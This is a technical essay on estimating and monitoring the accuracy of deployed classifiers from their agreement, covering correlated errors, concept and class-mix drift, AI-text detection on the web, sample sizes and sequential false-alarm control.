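Two classifiers with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.4 between their errors are both wrong on 4.6% of items. If one is replaced by a classifier with a 20% error rate, both are wrong on 5.1% of items, even though their correlation is only 0.26. Kohli found that keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel from 2.2 to 1.9 independent votes, partly because fewer judges remained and partly because the best ones failed on the same items.

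Giving each classifier a separate set of features, as in the spam-blog study, leaves it with less information, and a change that affects every set still causes all the classifiers to fail.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without labels. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. After the team adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the data set. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It also requires items with opposites, which emails and X-rays don't have.

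**Models of dependence.** Medical statisticians have tried to include shared errors in the equations. Pamela Vacek (1985), in *The Effect of Conditional Dependence on the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, added a covariance for each class, so the share of positives that two tests both detect becomes

sens₁ × sens₂ + c

Vacek showed that leaving out a positive c makes the tests look more accurate than they are. But each extra term adds an unknown. By Corrada-Emmanuel's count, three classifiers whose errors can be related in any way have 15 unknowns, but the vote patterns give only 7 equations. Four classifiers have 31 unknowns and 15 equations, so adding classifiers increases the shortfall.

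Practical models therefore restrict the links. They might assume that only one pair is linked, or that all shared errors come from a single hidden level of difficulty, as in the latent-trait models that Cerullo and colleagues tested. This can work much better than assuming independence if the restriction is right, but the restriction is also an assumption about errors the operator can't see.

**Independent groups of features.** Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) shows how to estimate a single model's error rate on unlabelled data if its features fall into three groups that are independent given the true label. The groups take the place of three classifiers. Features within a group can depend on each other in any way, so a spam filter might treat all of an email's words as one group. The method can handle new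 data that is very different from the training data, provided the groups stay independent given the true label. The operator has to find three such groups, and the model's loss has to split into a separate part for each one. A spam campaign that changes the words, links and sending addresses together would break the independence assumption.

**Correlation from a labelled reference period.** An operator with labels for the reference period can measure the second term in the equation for C₁₂ directly, subtract it from C₁₂ in later segments, and then apply the triplet formula. This method needs one batch of labels and no theory about why the errors are linked, but it does require the links to stay the same.

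### Why the correlation may not last

In the shared-failure example, the error correlations were all zero in the reference period, so the operator had nothing to subtract. In the new segment, they were 0.53 for classifiers 1 and 2, 0.45 for 1 and 3, and 0.38 for 2 and 3. Classifiers trained on the same past data are likely to have the same gaps, which may not show up until items of a kind missing from that data arrive.

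Subtracting the old value of the second term can give the wrong accuracy even if ρ stays constant. Suppose that every pair in the trio has a correlation of 0.33, both before and after classifier 1's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The second term depends on the error rates as well as on ρ, so it grows when classifier 1 gets worse. An operator who subtracts the old value will estimate classifier 1's new accuracy at 0.79, a drop of 11 points instead of 20. Assuming a constant ρ would give the right answer here, but the operator can't tell from the votes whether ρ or the second term stayed constant.

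A change in the mix of easy and hard items also changes the dependence between classifiers' errors. Suppose two classifiers each get 5% of easy items and 40% of hard items wrong, with independent errors within each group. When the share of hard items rises from 10% to 40%, the covariance between their errors rises from 0.011 to 0.029, even though their error rates on easy and hard items stay the same.

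In Kohli's tests, the average correlation between classifiers' errors stayed between 0.33 and 0.46 across different prompts, data sets and a separate task of choosing the better of two answers. That is encouraging, but how often all the classifiers fail together can change greatly even when the average correlation is stable. When Chen asked the same graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the share that every model got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7%. The format therefore matters a lot, though some of the increase is probably because weak models could no longer guess the right option.

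*Wrong Together* (2026) comes closest to testing whether old labels can correct shared errors. It studies models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. The simulators shared 58% of their error variance. Using labelled data from some countries to correct the shared error in others reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction left a shared part that varied by country, equal to 21% of the original variance, which disagreement between the simulators could not measure. Although the paper compares countries rather than time periods, old labels will probably have a similar effect, removing some of the shared error but leaving the part that is new.

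### Testing a particular deployment

An operator can settle whether independence is a good enough assumption for their own classifiers by replaying old data whose labels have since arrived:

1. Choose a reference period and several later segments, including those with the largest known changes.
2. Draw a random sample of items from each segment and obtain any missing labels. Labelling only the disagreements would leave out the shared errors.
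3. Within each class, compare how often each pair, and all the classifiers together, were wrong with the product of their error rates.
4. Estimate each classifier's accuracy from the votes alone, and compare its estimated change since the reference period with its true change.

The last step matters most, because correlated errors do little harm if the estimates still follow real declines. If the correlation was large but steady, subtracting it may be enough. If shared errors jumped whenever the data changed, the operator shouldn't rely on accuracies calculated from these classifiers' votes.

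The replay covers only past changes, and the next change may be the first to make every classifier fail. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before trusting agreement in a new domain. An operator can do the same in each new segment, focusing on items where all the classifiers agree. In the shared-failure example, the error rate on these items rises from 1.2% before the campaign to 34% during it. A person who labels 30 of them would usually find no errors before the campaign and about ten during it.

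## Whether accuracy fell or the population changed

Even when classifiers make errors independently, they can lose accuracy without any change in how often they agree, and their agreement can change while each stays as accurate on both classes as before. So whether or not agreement changes, the operator still has to find out what happened to the classifiers, the items and the correct labels.

### Concept changes that leave no trace

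Most deployed classifiers are frozen, meaning that they always give the same label to the same item. Let fᵢ(x) be classifier i's label for item x, and let yₜ(x) be the correct label in segment t. Then

accuracy of classifier i = probability that fᵢ(x) = yₜ(x)

agreement of classifiers i and j = probability that fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x)

Agreement between classifiers is calculated from their outputs alone, without the correct labels. If the correct labels for items change but the distribution of items does not, accuracy can fall sharply while the agreement rates and vote-pattern counts vary only by chance. Longer segments, more classifiers or a better formula would not reveal the drop, because the counts would still not depend on the correct labels.

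In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) used 46,694 router records from the telecommunications company Ericsson to predict network congestion in the next hour. Equipment upgrades twice changed how the delay and stability of traffic related to congestion, but the inputs did not drift.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* describes such a case, using a simulator that imitated a survey on mental health among technology workers. The classifier predicted whether each person had sought treatment. Over 20 steps, the simulator halved the strength of the link between treatment and a person's report that mental health interfered with their work. An operator would have seen the same mix of answers throughout, but the classifier's precision fell below 0.70 because that link had weakened.

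The input monitors raised some alarms, but these were no guide to precision. A test of reconstruction error never raised an alarm, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the three most important inputs found no significant change. A monitor of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, raised an alarm at 14 of 21 measurements. It did so when precision was at its highest, 0.80, but not at a later step when precision was 0.66. The paper attributes these alarms to sampling noise across 22 inputs. A random forest trained on the same survey lost precision much as the main classifier did. The experiment did not measure how often the two classifiers agreed, but with the inputs unchanged, their agreement could have varied only by chance.

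This also limits Mazzetto and colleagues' extension of their analysis to concept change. The extension replaces the fixed correct label with one that varies over time, both in the definition of accuracy and in the assumption of independent errors. The theorem still holds, but it can't apply to a pure concept change, in which the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs doesn't. If three informative classifiers make independent errors within each class and all have accuracies above 0.5, the shares of the eight vote patterns determine their accuracies. Frozen classifiers produce the same shares when the distribution of inputs is unchanged, so if the accuracy of one changed, at least one of these assumptions must have failed before or after the change.

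Suppose a new content policy reverses the correct label for 10% of the items, and the three classifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 all used to label those items correctly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracies | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Agreement rates | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 |
| Triplet estimates | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Items that all three get wrong | 0.6% | 10.6% |
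| The same, if errors were independent | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Here the concept change has made the classifiers' errors dependent. Reversing a random 10% of the labels would do the same, because wherever a label was reversed, all the classifiers that had been right would become wrong. If the policy reversed every label, the errors would stay independent, but all three accuracies would drop below 0.5.

The extension is still useful when the votes change along with the concept, for example if spammers adopt new tactics in the same month that the operator adopts a new definition of spam. Mazzetto and colleagues also allow for changes in the labellers that alter the votes, such as a person getting tired or a sensor responding to temperature.

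### When only the class mix changes

A change in class mix creates the opposite problem, because it changes the agreement rates even though each classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose three classifiers each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, with independent errors within each class. Any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of positive items and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of negative ones. If the share of positives falls from 50% to 20%, agreement falls from 67% to 58%. If an alarm goes off when agreement drops below 95% of the reference rate, a fall to 38% positives is enough to trigger it.

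But agreement would also fall to 0.58 if the class mix stayed the same and all three sensitivities dropped to about 0.76:

| | Reference period | Fewer positives | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive items | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Agreement of each pair | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
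| Triplet estimate of accuracy | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unanimous positives per 2,000 items | 793 | 394 | 511 |
| Unanimous negatives per 2,000 items | 217 | 346 | 229 |

The triplet formula overestimates accuracy by about 4 points both in the reference period and after the change in mix, so its estimate of the fall is about right. But its estimate would be the same if sensitivity had fallen instead, because both changes produce the same agreement rates. The vote-pattern counts differ, because unanimous negatives become much more common when positives become rarer but hardly change when sensitivity falls. The eight-pattern solution can therefore tell the two explanations apart if errors are independent within each class. Hui and Walter's method instead assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

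A change in the class mix can also hide a decline. Suppose the classifiers instead have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, so they agree more often on negatives than on positives. If positives fall from 50% to 20% of items and specificity falls to 0.82, the agreement rate stays at 0.67. An alarm based on agreement doesn't go off, even though the classifiers now wrongly flag 18% of negative items instead of 10%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the decline either, since it rises from 0.75 to 0.78.

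Whether a change in class mix counts as performance drift depends partly on definitions. If performance drift means a change in accuracy, the fall from 0.75 to 0.66 counts. Users would notice it too, because the share of flagged items that are truly positive drops from 69% to 36%. A program that labelled everything negative would now be more accurate, at 80%. But the classifier itself hasn't broken, and retraining it on more data with the old mix would probably change little. Requiring stronger evidence before it labels an item positive would be an easier remedy.

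It therefore seems best to count this as performance drift but report sensitivity and specificity separately. An operator who wants a single figure can average the two, weighted by the class mix of the reference period. In the example, accuracy computed this way stays at 0.75 when positives become rarer and falls to 0.68 when sensitivity drops.

### AI-generated text on the web

Visokay and colleagues faced this ambiguity when trying to estimate the share of web pages that contain text AI generated or edited. That share is the class mix, and changes in the classifiers' accuracy could distort their estimate of it. Their data were 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026.

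The researchers evaluated five detectors and used two. Open Pangram, a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only the pages containing English. They ran the same versions of both on every snapshot, so any change in the detectors' accuracy came from changes in the text.

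For a group of pages in which a share s contains AI text, the share that a detector flags is

s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.725 and a specificity of 0.955 flags 20% of the texts in a group. Then s, the share of AI text in the group, is about 23%. If sensitivity had fallen to 0.5, the same 20% would mean that s is about 34%. If specificity had instead fallen to 0.8, s would be zero.

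To measure specificity, the team used 30 snapshots from before 2022 as controls. Little AI text existed then, so they treated nearly all flags on these pages as false positives. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of the 20,100 control pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram flagged. This supports treating its flags on these pages as mistakes.

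Controls from before 2022 can't show how the detectors perform on later pages or how much AI text they miss. The team estimated sensitivity from labelled benchmarks, where Open Pangram caught 66% to 100% of English AI text, excluding the benchmark it had trained on. They then allowed each detector's sensitivity and specificity to shift once after the control period. They allowed a smaller shift in sensitivity because, after 2021, only a prior assumption distinguishes a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of AI text.

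They also had to assume that these shifts were the same for all pages in a broad language group, whatever their length, their type of domain or how well other sites linked to them. If every small group of pages had its own shift, each rise in flags could mean either more AI text or a worse detector. With a common shift, a group whose flags barely rise limits how much false positives can have risen in the others. But the model's estimates will be wrong if the detector drifts only on some groups. The team found that false positives clustered within domains, perhaps because site templates triggered them. If commercial sites had adopted new templates that triggered more false positives, the model would count some of the extra flags as AI text.

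The main estimate is that 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The result under other assumptions gives a better idea of the uncertainty:

| Assumption | Estimated share, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The detectors shift once after the control period (main model) | 23.6% |
| The same, with 14 variations in other settings | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| The detectors never shift | 27.7% |
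| The share of AI text in each group never changes | 5.2% |
| Specificity drifts gradually (pilot on a subsample) | 9% to 22% |

The large rise in AI text is hard to explain by changes in the detectors alone. The model could attribute the extra flags entirely to the detectors only if Open Pangram did no better than chance on English pages, and it then fitted the data far worse. The exact level of AI text is much less certain. In the pilot, gradual drift in specificity fitted about as well as a single shift, but it accounted for much of the late rise in flags, and the estimate then depended on how fast the team let specificity change. Visokay and colleagues therefore describe the final level as conditional on a single shift in specificity.

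Agreement between the detectors did little to show whether accuracy fell or the population changed. In the latest snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it had detected 34% to 73% of the AI text in benchmarks. On human text, the two detectors' errors were nearly independent: they flagged 5,278 of the same control pages, compared with 5,422 expected by chance. On AI text, they tended to miss the same items, with correlations between their misses of 0.18 to 0.48. Most of the information therefore came from the control pages, the benchmarks and a single detector.

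The pages without any English show how much these anchors matter. Only Open Pangram scored them, and the only benchmark for them used AI text from 2023-era models. Changing how far sensitivity could shift moved the estimate for these pages between 13.3% and 18.4%, while the estimate for English-only pages stayed at about 33%.

An operator who monitors classifiers has the same problem in reverse, because they want to measure accuracy and changes in the class mix make it harder. Assuming that either accuracy or the class mix changes slowly, or only once, can make up for some missing labels, but the answer will depend on that assumption.

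### Methods that name the cause

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) proposes a monitor that reports the kind of change with each alarm. The monitor compares a reference window with a recent one by training two models to predict which window an item came from. One model uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the correct label.

If the model that sees only the inputs can tell the windows apart, the inputs have drifted. If knowing the label makes the guesses better, then the relation between inputs and labels has changed. In information theory, with Z for the window, X for the input and Y for the label, the total difference splits into two parts:

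I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

Each term measures how much one learns about the window, from the input alone and then from the label once the input is known. With two equally likely windows, the total can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the inputs barely overlap, the input term uses up nearly all of this, so the label term must be small whether or not the concept changed. Oda's monitor therefore has three possible diagnoses:

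| Diagnosis | Evidence | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Real drift | The label term is clearly above zero | Retrain |
| Virtual drift | Only the input term is high | Keep or recalibrate the classifier |
| Incomparable | The input term exceeds 90% of ln 2 | Collect data or start a new reference period |

In 40 runs on simulated streams, ten of them without any change, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always gave the right diagnosis, after 500 to 1,650 items. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every concept change. The diagnosis also helps decide whether to retrain. When only the inputs changed, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. After one kind of concept change, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862.

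But the monitor needs true labels to detect a concept change. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 items, the monitor took 2,300 items to detect a concept change, up from 1,300. With a delay of 2,000 items, it took 3,300. The delays didn't affect detection of input drift. Without any labels, the method can detect input drift but not whether the concept also changed. The figure of 2,000 labels for retraining excludes the labels the monitor uses.

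A change in the class mix doesn't fit neatly into these categories, and Oda did not test it. In the earlier example, the chance that a flagged item was positive fell from 69% to 36% even though no item's correct label had changed. If the available inputs don't fully determine the label, the monitor could classify such a change as real drift and recommend retraining.

An alarm from a label-free method doesn't identify a cause. At best, these methods can avoid raising alarms over some harmless changes, as D3M did on the hospital records.

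### Stored items and small samples of labels

An operator can check whether a classifier itself has changed by storing a fixed set of items and rerunning every classifier on them at regular intervals. A frozen classifier should give each item the same label every time. If the labels differ, the classifier or its software has changed, regardless of any change in the live stream. This check is especially useful for language models that an outside company hosts and may update without notice. Their labels can also vary between runs, so the operator should run the set several times at the start to measure the normal variation.

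The check covers only the steps that come after storage. If an ageing X-ray tube degrades new images, the stored images won't show it. To test the whole system, the operator would have to scan the same physical object again.

Stored items can also reveal a concept change if people relabel them under the current rules. Since the items are the same, any difference between the old and new labels comes from the rules or the people applying them. Having the same people also apply the old rules to some items helps separate these two causes.

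After an alarm, the operator can label a small random sample from the new segment. In the class-mix example, 200 labelled items would contain about 40 positives if the mix had changed, and the classifier would correctly flag about 36 of them. If sensitivity had fallen instead, the sample would contain about 100 positives, and the classifier would correctly flag about 76. This comparison doesn't assume that the classifiers' errors are independent.

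Labelling only after alarms is not enough, however, because a pure concept change never sets off an agreement alarm. The operator also needs some labels on a regular schedule. Pham and colleagues designed a method called CDSeer that makes a few of them go a long way:

1. Sort the latest 1,000 items into clusters of similar items.
2. Ask an expert to label one item from each cluster, or at most about 1% of the items.
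3. Keep the 15 most recent labels and spread them to similar unlabelled items.
4. Train a second model, called the inspector, on the result.
5. Run the inspector alongside the deployed classifier, and raise an alarm when their disagreement rises sharply.

Disagreement can reveal a concept change here because the inspector learns the new concept from the fresh labels, while the deployed classifier keeps applying the old one.

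The team tested CDSeer on the router data and two synthetic streams, SEA and Sine. Each of the three streams contained two concept changes and no input drift. For comparison, they ran the Page–Hinkley test on the classifier's true errors, which requires a label for every item.

| Data | Items labelled for CDSeer | CDSeer alarms that were correct | Changes CDSeer found | Changes found with all labels |
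|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 0.6% | 71% | 100% | 50% |
| SEA | 0.6% | 62% | 80% | 100% |
| Sine | 0.6% | 48% | 80% | 50% |

For the router data, 0.6% is about 280 labels. The test with all labels never raised a false alarm, whereas between 29% and 52% of CDSeer's alarms were false. These false alarms would waste a lot of work if each one led to retraining. The results are still encouraging, because no method that relies on the votes of frozen classifiers could have found any of these changes except by luck.

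Together, the checks distinguish the main causes:

| Cause | Rerun of stored items | New labels for stored items | Labelled sample of new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier changed | Its labels differ | No difference | Sensitivity or specificity differs |
| The concept changed | No difference | Correct labels differ | Sensitivity or specificity usually differs |
| The class mix changed | No difference | No difference | Only the share of positives differs |
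| Items became harder or unfamiliar | No difference | No difference | Sensitivity or specificity is lower |

The class mix can change at the same time as the items become harder. The labelled sample would then show a different share of positives and lower sensitivity or specificity. The operator could calculate how much accuracy would have changed with the old class mix and attribute the rest of the change to the new mix.

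The web study lacks pages with documented authorship from each year since 2022 and from each group of pages. Testing the detectors on such pages would show whether the detectors' accuracy shifted once or gradually, and whether it shifted equally on commercial, government and university sites. These pages are hard to find because few sites record which of their text AI wrote. A company that monitors its own classifiers can usually get this kind of evidence more easily, because it can pay people to label its items.

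## How much data a segment needs

Even when nothing has changed in the classifiers, the items or the correct labels, agreement varies from one segment to the next, because each segment is a different sample. Longer segments reduce this noise but are slower to reveal a change.

### Noise and delay

If items are independent and the long-run agreement rate is a, the rate in a segment of n items has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of

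√(a(1 − a)/n)

For a pair that agrees on 74% of items, this is 4.4 percentage points with 100 items, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000.

To detect a fall from a₁ to a₂, the operator compares two noisy rates, one from the reference period and one from the new segment. If both have the same length, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

items. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call its power. A fall from 0.74 to 0.69 requires 7.85 × 0.406 / 0.0025, or about 1,280 items per segment. If the reference period is so long that its own noise is negligible, about 620 new items are enough.

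Agreement can fall by less than accuracy does. When classifier 2 has an accuracy of 0.8 and errors are independent, agreement falls by only 60% of the drop in classifier 1's accuracy. The table shows how many items each segment needs to detect a given decline in accuracy from agreement, and how many labelled items would detect the same decline directly.

| Classifier 1's accuracy falls from 0.90 to | Agreement falls from 0.74 to | Unlabelled items per segment | Labelled items per segment |
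|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 230 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 890 | 200 |
| 0.82 | 0.69 | 1,280 | 270 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 3,470 | 680 |
| 0.88 | 0.73 | 21,300 | 3,840 |

Suppose a filter receives 200 emails a day, and its agreement with a second filter drops from 0.74 to 0.69 for one week. A test on that week's 1,400 emails, against a reference of equal length, detects the drop 84% of the time. A test on a single day's emails detects it only 20% of the time, and a test on the whole month only 30%, because the three good weeks reduce the average drop to 1.2 points.

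### The spam-blog rule

Chinavle and colleagues retrained when agreement over 100 blogs fell below 72.2%, which is 95% of the reference rate of 76%. Even if the true rate had stayed at 76%, two classifiers would have agreed on 72 or fewer of 100 blogs about one time in five. Over the 14 checks in a run, there would be nearly three false alarms on average.

The rule triggered retraining only 1.2 times per run in the first experiment, probably because retraining raised agreement to around 79.5%, far enough above the threshold that each check had about a 4% chance of a false alarm. Without retraining, the team measured 69.5% agreement, and at that level a check on 100 blogs would miss the fall about a quarter of the time.

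With the same threshold, segments of about 340 blogs would have cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, and segments of about 1,200 to 0.1%. A fixed fraction such as 95% is therefore hard to interpret without the segment length.

### From agreement to accuracy

The triplet formula uses C = 2a − 1, which has a standard error of √((1 − C²)/n) for n items. For two classifiers with accuracies of 0.7, C is 0.16 and its standard error is 0.099 for 100 items. The measured C will then be negative by chance about 5% of the time, which leaves the formula with no real solution.

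Dividing by such a small number causes larger errors. After classifier 1 fell to 0.7 in the earlier example, the three C values were 0.24, 0.16 and 0.24, and the estimate for classifier 2 was (1 + √(0.24 × 0.24 / 0.16)) / 2 = 0.80. If the middle value is one standard error too low, at 0.06, the estimate rises to 0.99. If it is one standard error too high, at 0.26, the estimate falls to 0.74. Hui and Walter's method is unstable for a similar reason when two segments have nearly the same class mix.

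Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, show how to calculate the uncertainty. They treat the formula as a straight line near the observed rates and combine the noise in the three rates, allowing for the fact that two rates that share a classifier tend to move together. Applied to the trio with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their method gives these standard errors for a segment of 1,000 items:

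| Classifier | Standard error of estimated accuracy | Labelled items that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.9) | 2.5 points | 145 |
| 2 (0.8) | 2.1 points | 350 |
| 3 (0.7) | 1.9 points | 610 |

The best classifier has the least precise accuracy estimate, because its formula divides by the agreement between the two weaker classifiers. Even so, detecting a fall in its accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8 takes about 1,000 items per segment, slightly more than the 890 needed for the simple agreement test. The operator also learns which classifier failed, if the classifiers' errors are independent.

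An earlier paper by the same team, *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014), simulated three workers with error rates of 20% or 30%. Its estimates of those rates were off by an average of 5.5 percentage points after 200 tasks and 3.0 after 500. Scoring the workers against the majority answer gave an average error of about 6 points in both cases, because more data does not remove that method's bias.

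**Bootstrap intervals.** An operator who prefers not to do the algebra can get an interval by resampling:

1. Draw n items at random from the segment, with replacement. Keep all the classifiers' votes on an item together.
2. Recalculate the agreement rates and the accuracies.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.
4. Count how many repetitions gave impossible results. If more than a few did, the segment is too short for the formula.

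Keeping the votes together preserves the correlations between the agreement rates. The earlier of the two crowdsourcing papers used cautious bounds that did not use these correlations. Accounting for them reduced the average width of a 50% interval for three workers and 100 tasks from 0.11 to 0.07.

Intervals of this kind don't account for error caused by a false assumption. The cautious intervals still performed fairly well on three sets of real answers, even though the workers tended to fail on the same hard tasks. But those sets had at most 388 tasks, so the intervals were wide enough to include the true value despite some bias. With 100,000 items, the 95% interval for classifier 1 would extend only half a point either side of the estimate, and shared errors could still make that estimate 10 points too high.

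### Why the worst-case guarantee asks for millions

Mazzetto and colleagues bound the error of the triplet formula for any accuracies above a chosen minimum. With three classifiers and a window of r items without drift, the error in every C is at most √(2 ln 60 / r) with probability at least 0.9. The error in each estimated accuracy is then at most 2.5/τ² times that bound, where τ is the minimum margin by which the classifiers beat chance.

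If every accuracy is at least 0.7, then τ is 0.2 and the multiplier is 62.5. To guarantee accuracies within 0.05, the operator needs every C to within 0.0008, which takes

r = 2 ln 60 / 0.0008² ≈ 12.8 million items

That figure assumes the operator already knows that the window contains no drift. With the settings used in the adaptive algorithm's experiments, the full theorem would require about 140 billion.

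Ordinary statistics gives a much smaller figure. If all three accuracies are 0.7, about 1,900 items will put all three estimates within 0.05 of the truth 90% of the time. Most of the gap comes from the multiplier of 62.5, which is set for the least favourable combination of accuracies and errors. With accuracies of 0.7, the error in an accuracy estimate is less than twice the error in the C values, even if the errors in all three C values push the same way. The smaller figure also fits the team's simulation much better, since the estimates there recovered within stable blocks of 5,000 and 10,000 items. An operator should therefore plan segment lengths with standard errors and simulations.

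### Checking again and again

A 5% false-alarm rate makes sense for a single test, but a monitor runs many. If w tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^w, where α is the rate for each test. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) gives the example of five tests at 5%, which have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Weekly tests at the same rate have a 93% chance over a year.

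More classifiers make this worse because each check compares every pair. Three classifiers have three pairs, so weekly checks require 156 comparisons a year. The five classifiers in the spam study had ten pairs.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% allows each of the 156 comparisons a 0.032% chance, which raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 3.60. Detecting the fall from 0.74 to 0.69 then takes about 3,200 items per segment instead of 1,280. The correction is still valid when pairs share classifiers, but the sharing makes it somewhat stricter than necessary.

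Many monitors use overlapping windows instead, such as the latest 1,000 items, and test again whenever an item arrives, so consecutive tests share nearly all their data. Ackerman and colleagues calculated that 81 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 98.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm. They found that the chance is lower with overlapping windows but still far above 5%.

Thresholds are hard to calculate for overlapping windows. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) points out that a window that has just passed a test will probably pass the next one, so a fixed threshold gives fewer false alarms than intended, by an unknown amount. The paper therefore varies the threshold over time. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead limits the chance of any false alarm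 within a given number of days, which a hospital or a moderation team can easily interpret. Segments that don't overlap avoid the problem, but each test has to wait until its segment ends.

The failure probability in Mazzetto and colleagues' theorem also applies to each moment separately, so at their setting of 0.1, the guarantee allows an average of up to 2,000 failures in a stream of 20,000 items.

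### Tests that allow constant checking

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any fixed-sample test will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored a language model that graded another system's answers by comparing its grades with fixed human ones. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

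Li's alternative, an *e-process*, works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. For agreement, it could run as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1. The claim is that the agreement rate is at least 0.74.
2. When the classifiers disagree on an item, multiply the wealth by 1.19. When they agree, multiply it by 0.93.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If the claim is true, the bets make no profit on average, since 0.26 × 1.19 + 0.74 × 0.93 is about 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator looks. With three pairs, the threshold becomes 60.

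If agreement is 0.69 from the start, the alarm sounds after about 480 items on average. The wealth shrinks while the classifiers are working well, so a later decline takes longer to detect. After 1,000 items of good performance, the wealth is typically about 1/420, and the alarm then sounds about 1,450 items after the decline starts. To reduce this delay, an operator can restart the process in each segment with a share of the yearly false-alarm budget. Another option is an *e-detector*, which effectively starts a new process at every item and limits how often false alarms occur, instead of the chance of ever having one.

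*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequential monitor that estimates errors instead of counting agreement. A second model, trained on labelled data, predicts how large the deployed model's error will be on each item, and the monitor flags the item as a probable large error if the prediction exceeds a chosen threshold. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged items with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a chosen probability. It subtracts the share of items wrongly flagged in the reference data and raises an alarm when the lower limit of the result exceeds the reference level.

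The limit on false alarms depends on one assumption, that wrongly flagged items never become more common, on average, than they were in the reference data. An operator could flag items when a second classifier disagrees with the first, but if the second got worse, it would disagree with more correct answers and break the assumption.

On artificial changes to four data sets, the monitor detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, the team trained a model for each state in 2014 and tested it on other states and later years. The change started at item 3,300, and the monitor detected 48% of the harmful changes, at item 3,727 on average. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The low detection rate is less serious than it looks, because the team counted even very small increases in error as harmful. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec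 and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that keep adapting, using the model's own confidence in place of the second model.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that operators can't easily check such assumptions. At each step, their method receives one item with a true label and 15 without. It uses another model to label the 15 and corrects the bias in that model's labels with the true labels, so it needs no assumption about the model's quality.

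In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test. Using some 11,400 unlabelled items therefore saved only about 40 labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that applies the same idea to weekly batches, though each batch needs enough labels for its estimate to be roughly normally distributed.

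### Dependent items and rare classes

These sample sizes assume that items are independent. Suppose instead that emails arrive in campaigns of 20 near-copies, and that two filters' agreement on one copy has a correlation of 0.5 with their agreement on another copy from the same campaign. The variance of the agreement rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as large, so 1,000 emails give an estimate only as precise as about 95 independent ones would. A bootstrap should resample whole campaigns, or whole days, instead of single emails.

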